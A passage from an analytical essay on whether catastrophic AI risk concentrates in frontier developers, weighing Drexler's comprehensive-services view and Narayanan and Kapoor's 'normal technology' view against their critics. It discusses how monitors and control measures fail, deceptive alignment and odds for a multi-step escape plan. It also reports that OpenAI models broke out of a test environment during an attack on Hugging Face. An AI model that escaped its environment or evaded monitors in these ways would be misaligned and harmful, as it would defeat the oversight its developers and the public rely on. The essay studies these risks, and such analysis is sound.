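Dividing the work would also have safety advantages. Developers could test each component separately, commission rival designs and use one system to look for faults in another. Pressure to be efficient would help too, he argues, because a component that spent computation on anything but its task, such as planning to take over the world, would lose out to one that didn't.

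If Drexler is right, the second premise of the concentration argument, that only frontier general systems reach a dangerous level, is doubtful, because specialised services that can collectively do anything can collectively do dangerous things. This would refute the stronger reading, on which the number of narrow models makes no difference. It would not be reassuring, though, because many combinations of services could then provide dangerous abilities.

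However, one of Drexler's own observations gives some support to the concentration argument. A manufacturer of self-driving cars collects the experience of its whole fleet, trains one improved system centrally, and sends it to every car. With *N* cars, it gathers experience *N* times as fast as it would with one, and it spreads the training costs over *N* vehicles. Drexler presents this as a reason to stop thinking of AI systems as individuals that learn alone, but it is also a reason to expect a few large developers to get ahead, because the developer with the largest fleet learns fastest.

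### The objections of 2019

The most thorough early criticism is *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler several times. Ngo argues that if the individual services are powerful, it is hard to make each one safe, but if they are weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

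Ngo argues that many tasks don't split neatly into services. While writing his critique, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. A network might well learn to divide the work internally, but Drexler's proposal requires each part to do a job that people can recognise. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as a person. Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If the services turn out to need similar faculties too, it will be cheaper to build those once, in a single system.

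Rohin Shah reached a similar view from the history of machine learning. Systems trained as a whole, from input to output, had displaced systems assembled from hand-designed parts in computer vision and then in language processing, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches need less computation, but he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later argued in an exchange with Drexler that either the separate services lack what is central to intelligence, or one of them has enough of it to recreate the whole problem of controlling a general AI.

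Drexler's report responds to the point about training with the example of a car that drives well and makes witty conversation with its passengers. He thinks it is implausible that the best way to build such a car is to train one undifferentiated system on both tasks. Components trained in depth for one purpose are also useful for others. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but a component that has learned how people behave elsewhere can predict that children do this. Drexler has replied to critics who said he underrated general intelligence that services are a way of implementing it and that he never meant them as a substitute.

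Ngo thinks that even a successful collection of services would gradually become an agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company no longer needs the executive. The result is an integrated system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his report, though, Drexler expects people to hand over only fast, tactical decisions. He argues that strategy depends more on quality than on speed, that a system able to make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, and that senior people like to keep their authority.

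So far, developers' practice fits both views. Anthropic uses software to check its agents' actions because there are too many for staff to check, but people still choose what the research is for. Drexler's line between tactics and strategy has held in that case, but it will last only as long as the people in charge want to keep it, and a rival who drops it may move faster.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was more sympathetic. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services could be safer and easier to control than general-purpose agents, and might help contain agents that go wrong. He worries that malicious people could misuse the services, and that it would still be hard to make AI systems aim at broadly good results. Drexler fully concedes the risk of misuse.

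### Two kinds of lumpiness

According to the economist Robin Hanson, Drexler and his critics agree that it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what goes on inside them, but they disagree about how large the most efficient service would be. Hanson calls a set of tasks lumpy if one system can do them together much more efficiently than several systems could separately. Large lumps are the worrying ones, because a system that covers a wide range of tasks could do a lot of harm if it had the wrong values.

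Hanson had already spent years on a different kind of lumpiness, that of innovation. In 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed, about whether one AI project could suddenly race past the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improves its own design becomes better at making the next improvement. A small project might therefore go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone else caught up. He cited human evolution as support, since fairly modest changes to an ape's brain made an enormous practical difference. Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small advances that are leaked, sold and spread between competitors, so leaders rarely get far ahead. Summarising his position in 2019, he wrote that such a sudden local leap is unlikely because "innovation is rarely that lumpy".

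Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks are independent of each other, which gives four possible worlds.

| | Innovation comes in many small steps | Innovation comes in a few big leaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks split easily** | Many suppliers sell many services | One developer owns the best of every service |
| **Tasks come in large lumps** | Several developers have comparable general agents | One developer has the only top general agent |

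The concentration argument is strongest in the bottom right corner, and Drexler's picture is most reassuring in the top left. In the bottom left, general agents are powerful but have peers, so Drexler's argument about value fails, though his argument about defence may still hold. In the top right, no dangerous agent exists, but one organisation has abilities nobody else can match and could use them to seize power.

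Hanson thinks critics of Drexler repeat an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and the monopolists to merge into a handful of firms that ran everything. Economists have since found that firms tend to keep work in-house if it needs close coordination with their main decisions or if a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient, so most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson adds that beginners in software similarly overestimate how easily they could build one huge unstructured program.

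The comparison with firms is useful but may not hold for AI. Large firms suffer because managers can't follow what thousands of employees are doing and because employees have their own interests. Using copies of one model might reduce both problems, and copies cost little to create. If so, the economic forces that limit the size of firms would limit AI systems less. Hanson argues more convincingly that today's machine-learning systems have considerable internal structure and that larger ones will need more. But structure inside a system that one developer trains and runs is different from a market of separate suppliers.

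### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. About four years later, with GPT-4 in use, Drexler reviewed the report. He thought its abstract picture of how people develop and organise AI still fitted, though language models were far from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but a single general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

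He kept his conclusion but changed his argument for it. He now argued that general models make specialised services easier to build, because they are easy to adapt to particular jobs through further training and instructions. But he conceded that general agents might be built more directly than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to develop them. He also judged that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more valuable than services, and he attributed their appeal to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of thinking of AI as a person.

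Critics also misjudged how AI would develop. Ngo had found it plausible that deep learning would master one profession after another from large numbers of examples, without learning to reason in general ways, so that AI could replace most lawyers while understanding little law. Instead, the same models became useful to lawyers, programmers and biologists at about the same time, which fits Ngo's point about shared faculties better than the path he had found plausible.

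UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network illustrates the current state of the argument about value. The attack requires several quite different skills, which in a human team would probably belong to different people. Drexler would have expected such a job to go to a set of specialist components under a coordinator. Mythos Preview completed it as one general model with a standard set of tools. This doesn't prove that a team of specialist models would have done worse, since nobody reported running one, but a developer who already has the general model has little need to make the comparison.

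The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform have varied jobs and separate monitors, so they look more like what Drexler described. An observer who saw only the organisation chart might call them a collection of services. Specialised versions of frontier models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, also fit his revised view.

Services built on general models lack some of the safety that Drexler expected. He wrote in 2019 that a system would reliably lack abilities far from its task, as a vision system would lack theorem-proving. He reasoned that restricting what a component learned would restrict what it could do, even if nobody understood its inner workings. But when a general language model is used as a translator, its weights still contain the ability to write malware. Instructions and trained refusals keep the service to its task, but neither constrains a thief who copies the weights or an employee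 with a version that never refuses.

The same change weakens mutual checking. Drexler wanted systems to review each other's work, and he stressed that this depends on their being independent. Services built separately for different purposes are likely to have different blind spots, but copies of one model are likely to share them even when given different instructions. A monitor from the same model family as the agent it monitors may therefore miss the misbehaviour that the agent is prone to. A developer could use a rival's model as the monitor, but it would have to show the rival's system its most sensitive work.

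### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler's argument about defence starts from a definition in Bostrom's book. Bostrom calls the abilities that Karnofsky summarised, such as hacking and manipulation, "superpowers". An agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes this from a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards. A laptop that can break the ciphers of 1940 in minutes would have been a codebreaking superpower in 1940, but it is not one today.

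Drexler argues that very advanced AI would certainly bring supercapabilities, but that whether these give anyone a superpower depends on what everyone else has at the time. If advanced services are already widespread when the first hostile agent appears, it will be formidable by 2019 standards but outnumbered by the AI services around it. "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers," he writes.

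An invented example illustrates how much depends on the word "prepared". Suppose hacking ability equals the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the quality of the model running on it. A developer with 5% of the world's AI hardware would then need a model 19 times as good (95 divided by 5) as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. With 20% of the hardware, it would need a model four times as good. Both requirements are hard to meet, which supports Drexler's argument.

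But the rest of the world doesn't spend all its hardware on defence. If it spends 1%, the defenders have a little under 1% of the world's total, and a hostile system that controls the developer's whole 5% has more than five times as much, even if its model is no better than theirs. The developer also uses its chips to serve customers, so the real advantage would be smaller. And ability doesn't simply add up, since a thousand mediocre hackers may never find the flaw that one brilliant hacker finds. Still, the calculation shows that defensive capacity elsewhere in the economy doesn't help unless it is used against the threat in question.

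In Drexler's sketch of this preparation, advanced AI systems would first compete in simulation, with one side devising attacks and the other devising defences. The simulated physics would favour the attackers, and the defenders would have far more resources. Governments or other authorities would then deploy the defences that had held up, with a wide margin of safety. Afterwards, they would monitor the physical means available to untrustworthy actors and intervene when necessary. The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem of giving a powerful agent good values.

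He also thinks that an AI hacker's advantage has limits, because some operating systems come with mathematical proofs of their security and are therefore "unhackable". His example is seL4, a small operating-system core. That claim is too strong. The proofs cover only that core and depend on assumptions about the hardware it runs on, and most software has no such proof. AI could help extend proofs to more software, but power companies and hospitals would then have to replace the software they run.

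The difficulty of defence also varies with the type of harm. An update can remove a software flaw, at least on machines whose owners install it. An engineered pathogen is much harder to defend against, because even if an AI designed a vaccine on the first day, people would still have to make it and inject it. Drexler's surveillance would aim to stop the pathogen before anyone released it. That requires a close watch over laboratories and materials everywhere, and whoever runs such a system would be well placed to seize control of a state. He calls the services "impartial" and admits that they raise questions about constitutional order that his sketch can't settle.

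### Whether there would be time to prepare

The hardest question for the argument about defence is why there would be time to prepare. In the comments on Rohin Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked why nobody would build a unified agent from services, or use services to design one, as soon as that became possible. If someone did, hostile agents would arrive at about the same time as the abilities Drexler wants to use against them.

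Rohin Shah suggested that Drexler would deny that such an agent was much more capable than the services around it. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the report, which has a section on special defences against agents. If agents were no more capable than services, ordinary police and armies equipped with services would be enough. His best guess was that Drexler was relying on unified agents arriving later than services, because Drexler says that such agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs.

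Rohin Shah offered some support for a delay. The training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and he thought it unclear how to get from those to an agent with very long-term plans. Dai answered that long-term planning would itself be one of the services. Someone in a hurry could take a planning service that normally writes plans for people to inspect, remove the part that makes them readable, and feed the plans straight to machines. If the service were asked to cure cancer, no one would read its plan, which might wipe out humanity. Shah agreed that the question was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

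Developments up to 2026 support Dai's view. Language models provide the best services, and scaling them up and training them further also produced agents that can carry out attacks that would take an expert twenty hours. There was no long period in which the world had excellent specialised services but no general agents. Drexler later said that general agents may be more accessible than he had thought, which removes much of the reason to expect such a period.

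Developers can deliberately give defenders a head start, and to some extent they have. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software before others had comparable tools, it did on a small scale what Drexler had recommended. But such a head start lasts only while the developer leads and chooses to share. If Anthropic keeps its strongest model, Model 2, to itself, neither criminals nor defenders can use it, and if it ever went wrong, people outside the company would have only weaker tools to respond with.

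Drexler found it hard to imagine more AI capability "in a box" than in the world outside. This is still very likely true of total capability, since most AI chips are outside any one company. It is false of the best single model whenever a developer has one better than any it has released. The size of that gap matters a great deal. If it is as small as Anthropic's "somewhat more capable" implies, many copies of slightly weaker models might well be able to contain a rogue model. If it is as wide as the anonymous employees in Mills's report believe, Drexler's defenders may lack the peer-level systems he assumes.

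### How power could still concentrate

Drexler says in a section title that the services view "brings ample risks". Someone who can order any service can order a dangerous agent. Advanced services could help people who already intend harm, and he expects some threats that nobody has yet imagined. He thinks it possible or even likely that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and regards this as a particularly difficult problem. He also thinks so many people want to build general agents that someone will do so unless others actively prevent it. Looking back at the report later, he expected the main threat to be misaligned humans, through irresponsibility, malice or the pursuit of power.

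Ngo thought that services were much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, and that this was a reason to prioritize work on agents. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. The argument fails if work on services is much easier. It also treats the two as separate dangers, which is harder to do now that the same model weights are used for both.

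Drexler's most important concession to the concentration argument is that automating AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the runner-up. He also accepts that a strong enough lead in hacking, planning or technology could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. If progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that the leader keeps to itself, he writes, this could centralise strong capabilities in one group. He insists only that the research would still consist of many separate tasks, whoever was doing it.

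The services view is less reassuring than it first appears, because a company that kept the best version of every service to itself could be dangerous without a unified agent. Its staff or leaders could supply the goals. Of the four senses of "one system", the services view casts doubt on the single instance and on the coordinated group of instances with a shared aim, but not on the single developer. Drexler himself thought that centralisation might be good for policy, because governments would have fewer places to control, or bad, because dividing complementary abilities among organisations would make them depend on and watch one another.

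## The reply that risk arises when technology spreads into use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a reply to the concentration argument that, unlike Drexler's, does not depend on the form that advanced AI takes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that AI does most of its good and harm once people put it to use, and that new technology spreads into use slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

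This view counts mainly against the premise that a frontier system can cause a catastrophe even if its developer never releases it. It also casts doubt on the premise that one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because a system can be very capable without being in a position to do much. It doesn't support people who point to the number of harmless narrow models.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and assign no probabilities to it or to the alternatives. That is a sensible way to plan for the effects of AI on jobs, but it leaves out unlikely disasters that are still well worth preventing, such as one with a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

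### From invention to diffusion

They divide the path from laboratory result to social change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider growth in use, often after organisations, laws and habits have changed. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in invention need not cause a sudden jump in effects on society.

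Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from it at first, and the benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety can also slow innovation. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Ajeya Cotra, discussing the essay with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, divides this limit into two parts: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people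 may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people, disputes the lesson about driving. The group argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how inefficiently the software learned, and that this efficiency could improve. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent watching how people and objects move. But a general model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so past learning times are a weak guide to future ones.

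The two sides also read the figures on chatbots differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, a faster start than that of the personal computer, which reached 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also mentions press reports, which the US government denied, that officials had used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, which would take one session. Hours are a good guide to productivity but can miss risk, because a harmful use could take only an afternoon.

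### The survey of prediction tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence on high-stakes settings comes from narrow models. For *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they and several colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them. Examples include predicting crime, insurance risk and the mistreatment of children. Most of the tools use regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a fairly small set of hand-picked variables. Few use more complex methods, and none uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

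Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to the difficulty of testing a complicated model for safety in every situation where it will be used. The American software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in past records but didn't help detect sepsis in patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed.

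The survey is good evidence that institutions are slow to hand decisions about people to models they can't check, but it is poor evidence about catastrophe. None of the 50 tools could kill a million people, whichever statistical method it used, and the list leaves out programming, research and hacking, where language models are strongest. A long typical delay also doesn't prevent some organisations from adopting a system quickly. If 999 organisations wait ten years to use a new kind of system and one waits a week, the average wait is almost ten years, but the first dangerous use could come after a week.

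The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection. Its members think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative adopters, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their view, general models spread without the committees and contracts that a sepsis tool needs, because anyone can start using them.

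Both sides could be right about medicine. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, while a hospital that lets a model choose treatments has given up that decision. The survey is about handing over decisions, which people do seem reluctant to do when they may have to answer for the result. But neither figure bears directly on the concentration argument, because hospitals and law firms don't hold the strongest systems.

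### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion, so they instead use "capability" for what a system can do and "power" for the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge have given them enough power to change the climate.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe how people could lose control of AI in two steps. Greater capability would first have to bring an AI system greater power, and the system would then have to use that power against human interests. They accept that capability will probably keep rising. They say that people who fear superintelligence consider the first step inevitable and so concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first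 step and stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

Their methods come mostly from existing engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, which security specialists call least privilege. They can audit it before use, monitor it while it runs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them or the firm would lose to less careful competitors.

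The distinction between capability and power exposes a gap in the concentration argument. Model 2 on a machine with no network connection would have the same capability as Model 2 with free access to Anthropic's systems, but much less power. A test of hacking skill measures only capability. However, an operator can change a system's permissions in minutes, and developers have strong reasons to grant wide permissions to systems they use for research, so restrictions protect people only while someone maintains them.

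Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI, except in a few areas such as chess. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They dismiss an experiment in which a model persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. This makes their prediction about persuasion harder to refute than it looks, since even a model that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would not prove it wrong.

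The AI Futures Project sees no reason to expect the ceiling to lie near present human performance. Its members suggest that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting, but researchers later found better forecasters and better ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant a fixed biological limit. They argue that better tools improve people's forecasts too, so AI has to be compared with people who have those tools.

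That reply doesn't specify which AI the people have. If a developer keeps its strongest system to itself, that system should be compared with people using last year's model. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, which would narrow the gap between the strongest system and people using AI, so their prediction is more likely to hold under that policy than if Anthropic withholds Model 2.

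### Accidents, arms races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies that build and use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, that customers will often punish those that fail, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They allow for exceptions, such as a company so large that "it might take down civilization with it" before the market punished it. They also imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

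They use "arms race" to mean companies or countries competing to put increasingly powerful AI into use without enough oversight. They worry much less about races to develop better methods. Races to the bottom on safety have occurred in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, and regulators ended them by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, the more cautious have so far done better. Waymo, which has a reputation for care, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

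Social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators acted slowly, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI, arguing that it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that this omits the centre of the problem, because armed forces buy their AI from the same companies as everyone else.

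The history of regulation offers limited reassurance about AI. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises part of this reply as the claim that new technologies normally pass through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up. Society could recover from that period in coal mining because each accident was local and the survivors could learn from it. Whether it could do the same with AI depends on how bad the worst early accident could be, which is the question the concentration argument raises.

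Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse often can't be detected from the requests a model receives. Someone who wants to trick a company's employee with a fake email might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive message. Each task is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's program combines them into an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong downstream of the model, in spam filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would control the materials and equipment.

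These defences work no matter who makes the model, so they would help even against a thief who had copied a frontier model's weights and removed its refusals. Their weakness is that they must be in place before an attack and strong enough to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI tends to help defenders in cybersecurity because defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software first. That assumes defenders have tools about as good as the attacker's, as Drexler's defensive services also did.

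### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that research could show the risk was zero all along. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, they say, because no observation made today will reveal whether it will happen.

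They also argue that organisations test systems in minor roles before trusting them with major ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under testing and badly once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a system's internals, and that better AI makes deception easier to detect.

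The AI Futures Project denies that the two kinds of uncertainty differ so sharply, since forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. The project's members also recall that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. They interpret the essay as advice to give speculative risks low priority.

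That interpretation goes further than the text. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty, and they recommend measures that help whether or not the risk turns out to be real. But the asteroid supports the critics in one respect. While the chance of impact was 2%, the right response was to keep measuring and to think about how to deflect it, even though the true figure might have been zero.

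The argument from gradual trust depends on who is deciding whether to trust a model. A hospital will ask for evidence before it lets a model prescribe drugs, but a developer has to run the model to gather that evidence. The developer's engineers may also want to use it in their own work from the first day, in which case use begins during testing.

Their overall answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. It includes better defences, early warning, protection for whistleblowers and expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can have powerful AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could expose them all. Worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s.

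Narayanan and Kapoor argue that guarding a few systems closely, a natural response if danger lies in them, keeps the number of such systems small. They admit that openly released models would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. The AI Futures Project compares this to financial sanctions, which a government can impose more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. It says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open projects do.

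### When the developer is the first user

The reply clashes most clearly with the concentration argument in the case of the companies that build frontier systems. The AI Futures Project names AI developers, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most, and says that concerns about slow diffusion mostly do not apply to developers. Developers face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use their own models, and have already started using them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year in which coding agents took off among OpenAI's own researchers. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Anthropic, with 30,000 agents on its internal platform, has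 moved some way towards that number.

Most of the barriers in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are lower inside an AI developer. A hospital may refuse to share patients' records with an AI company, but a developer already owns the code and experimental results that its agents need. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, but a developer can record its own staff at work and train a model on what they do. Mistakes also do less harm, because a failed experiment wastes computing time, while a self-driving car that misjudges a left turn can kill a pedestrian.

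The best defense of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that internal use is itself deployment. Their definition of adoption covers any firm that decides to use a technology and does not exclude the firm that made it. An unreleased system with thousands of working instances is in use, so the controls they recommend apply to it. On this reading, their claim that risk arises at deployment still holds.

But the claim is then much less reassuring. When a technology spreads through an economy, thousands of hospitals, insurers and regulators can each refuse it, and everyone else learns from the early failures. With internal deployment, one organisation builds, tests and uses the system, and decides what outsiders hear about it. Its controls may be excellent, but no other organisation can refuse the system.

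In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is about barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". For risks that arise inside a developer, their reply depends almost entirely on the safety argument.

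The AI Futures Project accepts control as a useful early measure but doubts that it will last as systems improve. It compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A firm that fears common criminals can rely on good passwords and spam filters, but an intelligence agency that fears a hostile state must also ask whether its own officers are loyal, and no security procedure can settle that question for good. The comparison suits internal AI systems in one respect, because an agent that edits a company's code is already inside the defences, as an employee would be. It is weaker in another, because an employer can't read everything an officer types or restore him to an earlier state, as a company can with an agent.

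Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against something close to the internal scenario. They oppose "AI organizations", large groups of agents that work under a developer's control and in parallel with ordinary institutions. They fear that these would give AI systems more autonomy and resources, and so more power. The description doesn't quite fit Anthropic's agents, because they still work alongside its staff.

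Another answer is that there are limits to what internal use could achieve. AI as Normal Technology explains that Narayanan and Kapoor rarely discuss self-improving AI because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Technologik, makes the same point about internal deployment, arguing that faster model development doesn't remove the bottlenecks, which are "structural, not incidental".

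These bottlenecks probably limit benefits more than harms. A company that designs a new drug has to run clinical trials, satisfy regulators and persuade doctors to prescribe it, and research in a data centre can't make patients recover faster. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs nobody's approval. Both face physical obstacles, but much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from precautions against harm, which an attacker can skip.

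Unreliability may be the most useful of their barriers here, because it also hinders a system that has gone wrong. Suppose a plan to escape from a developer and seize resources needs 100 steps, and one failure at any step exposes it. If the system completes each step 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 37% of the time. At 95% a step it succeeds less than 1% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Because small gains in reliability make such a large difference, anyone who relies on this barrier needs to know how reliable the system currently is. The calculation also underestimates the plan's chance of success wherever the system can notice a mistake and try again without being detected.

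An AI system can be dangerous during testing, before it spreads into use. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face the first publicly known case of its type, and the OpenAI models responsible broke out of a test environment. To keep their claim about deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to count a test with tools and network access as a use of the technology. That seems fair, but it means deployment begins very early in a system's life.

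### What the two sides agreed

In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement of shared views by Narayanan, Kapoor, three members of the *AI 2027* team and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found surprisingly few.

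Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research with internal AI systems. *AI 2027* forecasts that this will bring very rapid gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow progress. Both sides agree that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic", because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. They want companies to quickly share information about capability trends, control methods and safety incidents with the public.

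The passage is conditional, so Narayanan and Kapoor can sign it and still think such gains unlikely. But they accept that what a company does privately could contribute to a catastrophe, a possibility their essay mostly left aside. The signatories also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give current systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and technology companies. A frontier developer that let its agents run its data centres would breach this rule without releasing anything.

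They still differ over strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* writers think AI will stop being a normal technology around the time strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework would have failed if developers built and deployed such AI within a decade. But they think nobody will build it in a laboratory, because it would need a long process of learning from the outside world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they had already conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

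At least one test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view concerns products rather than laboratories. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025–26. Such an assistant would be evidence about how fast products improve, but weak evidence about what a developer's private systems can do. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan still presented their newsletter as an analysis of AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

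The joint statement does bring them closer to their critics on when outsiders should examine frontier systems. In the essay, they approved of regulators concentrating on how people use AI and treated transparency rules for developers as an exception. The statement calls for independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly during training and at the end, which is before a company decides whether to release them.

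## Whether specialised models can cause a catastrophe

The concentration argument holds that only frontier general systems have the capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, an auditor who examines only those systems will miss little catastrophic risk from other models. Models trained on genetic and protein data give reason to doubt this claim about capabilities, though a bank's fraud detectors do not.

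### Biological design tools

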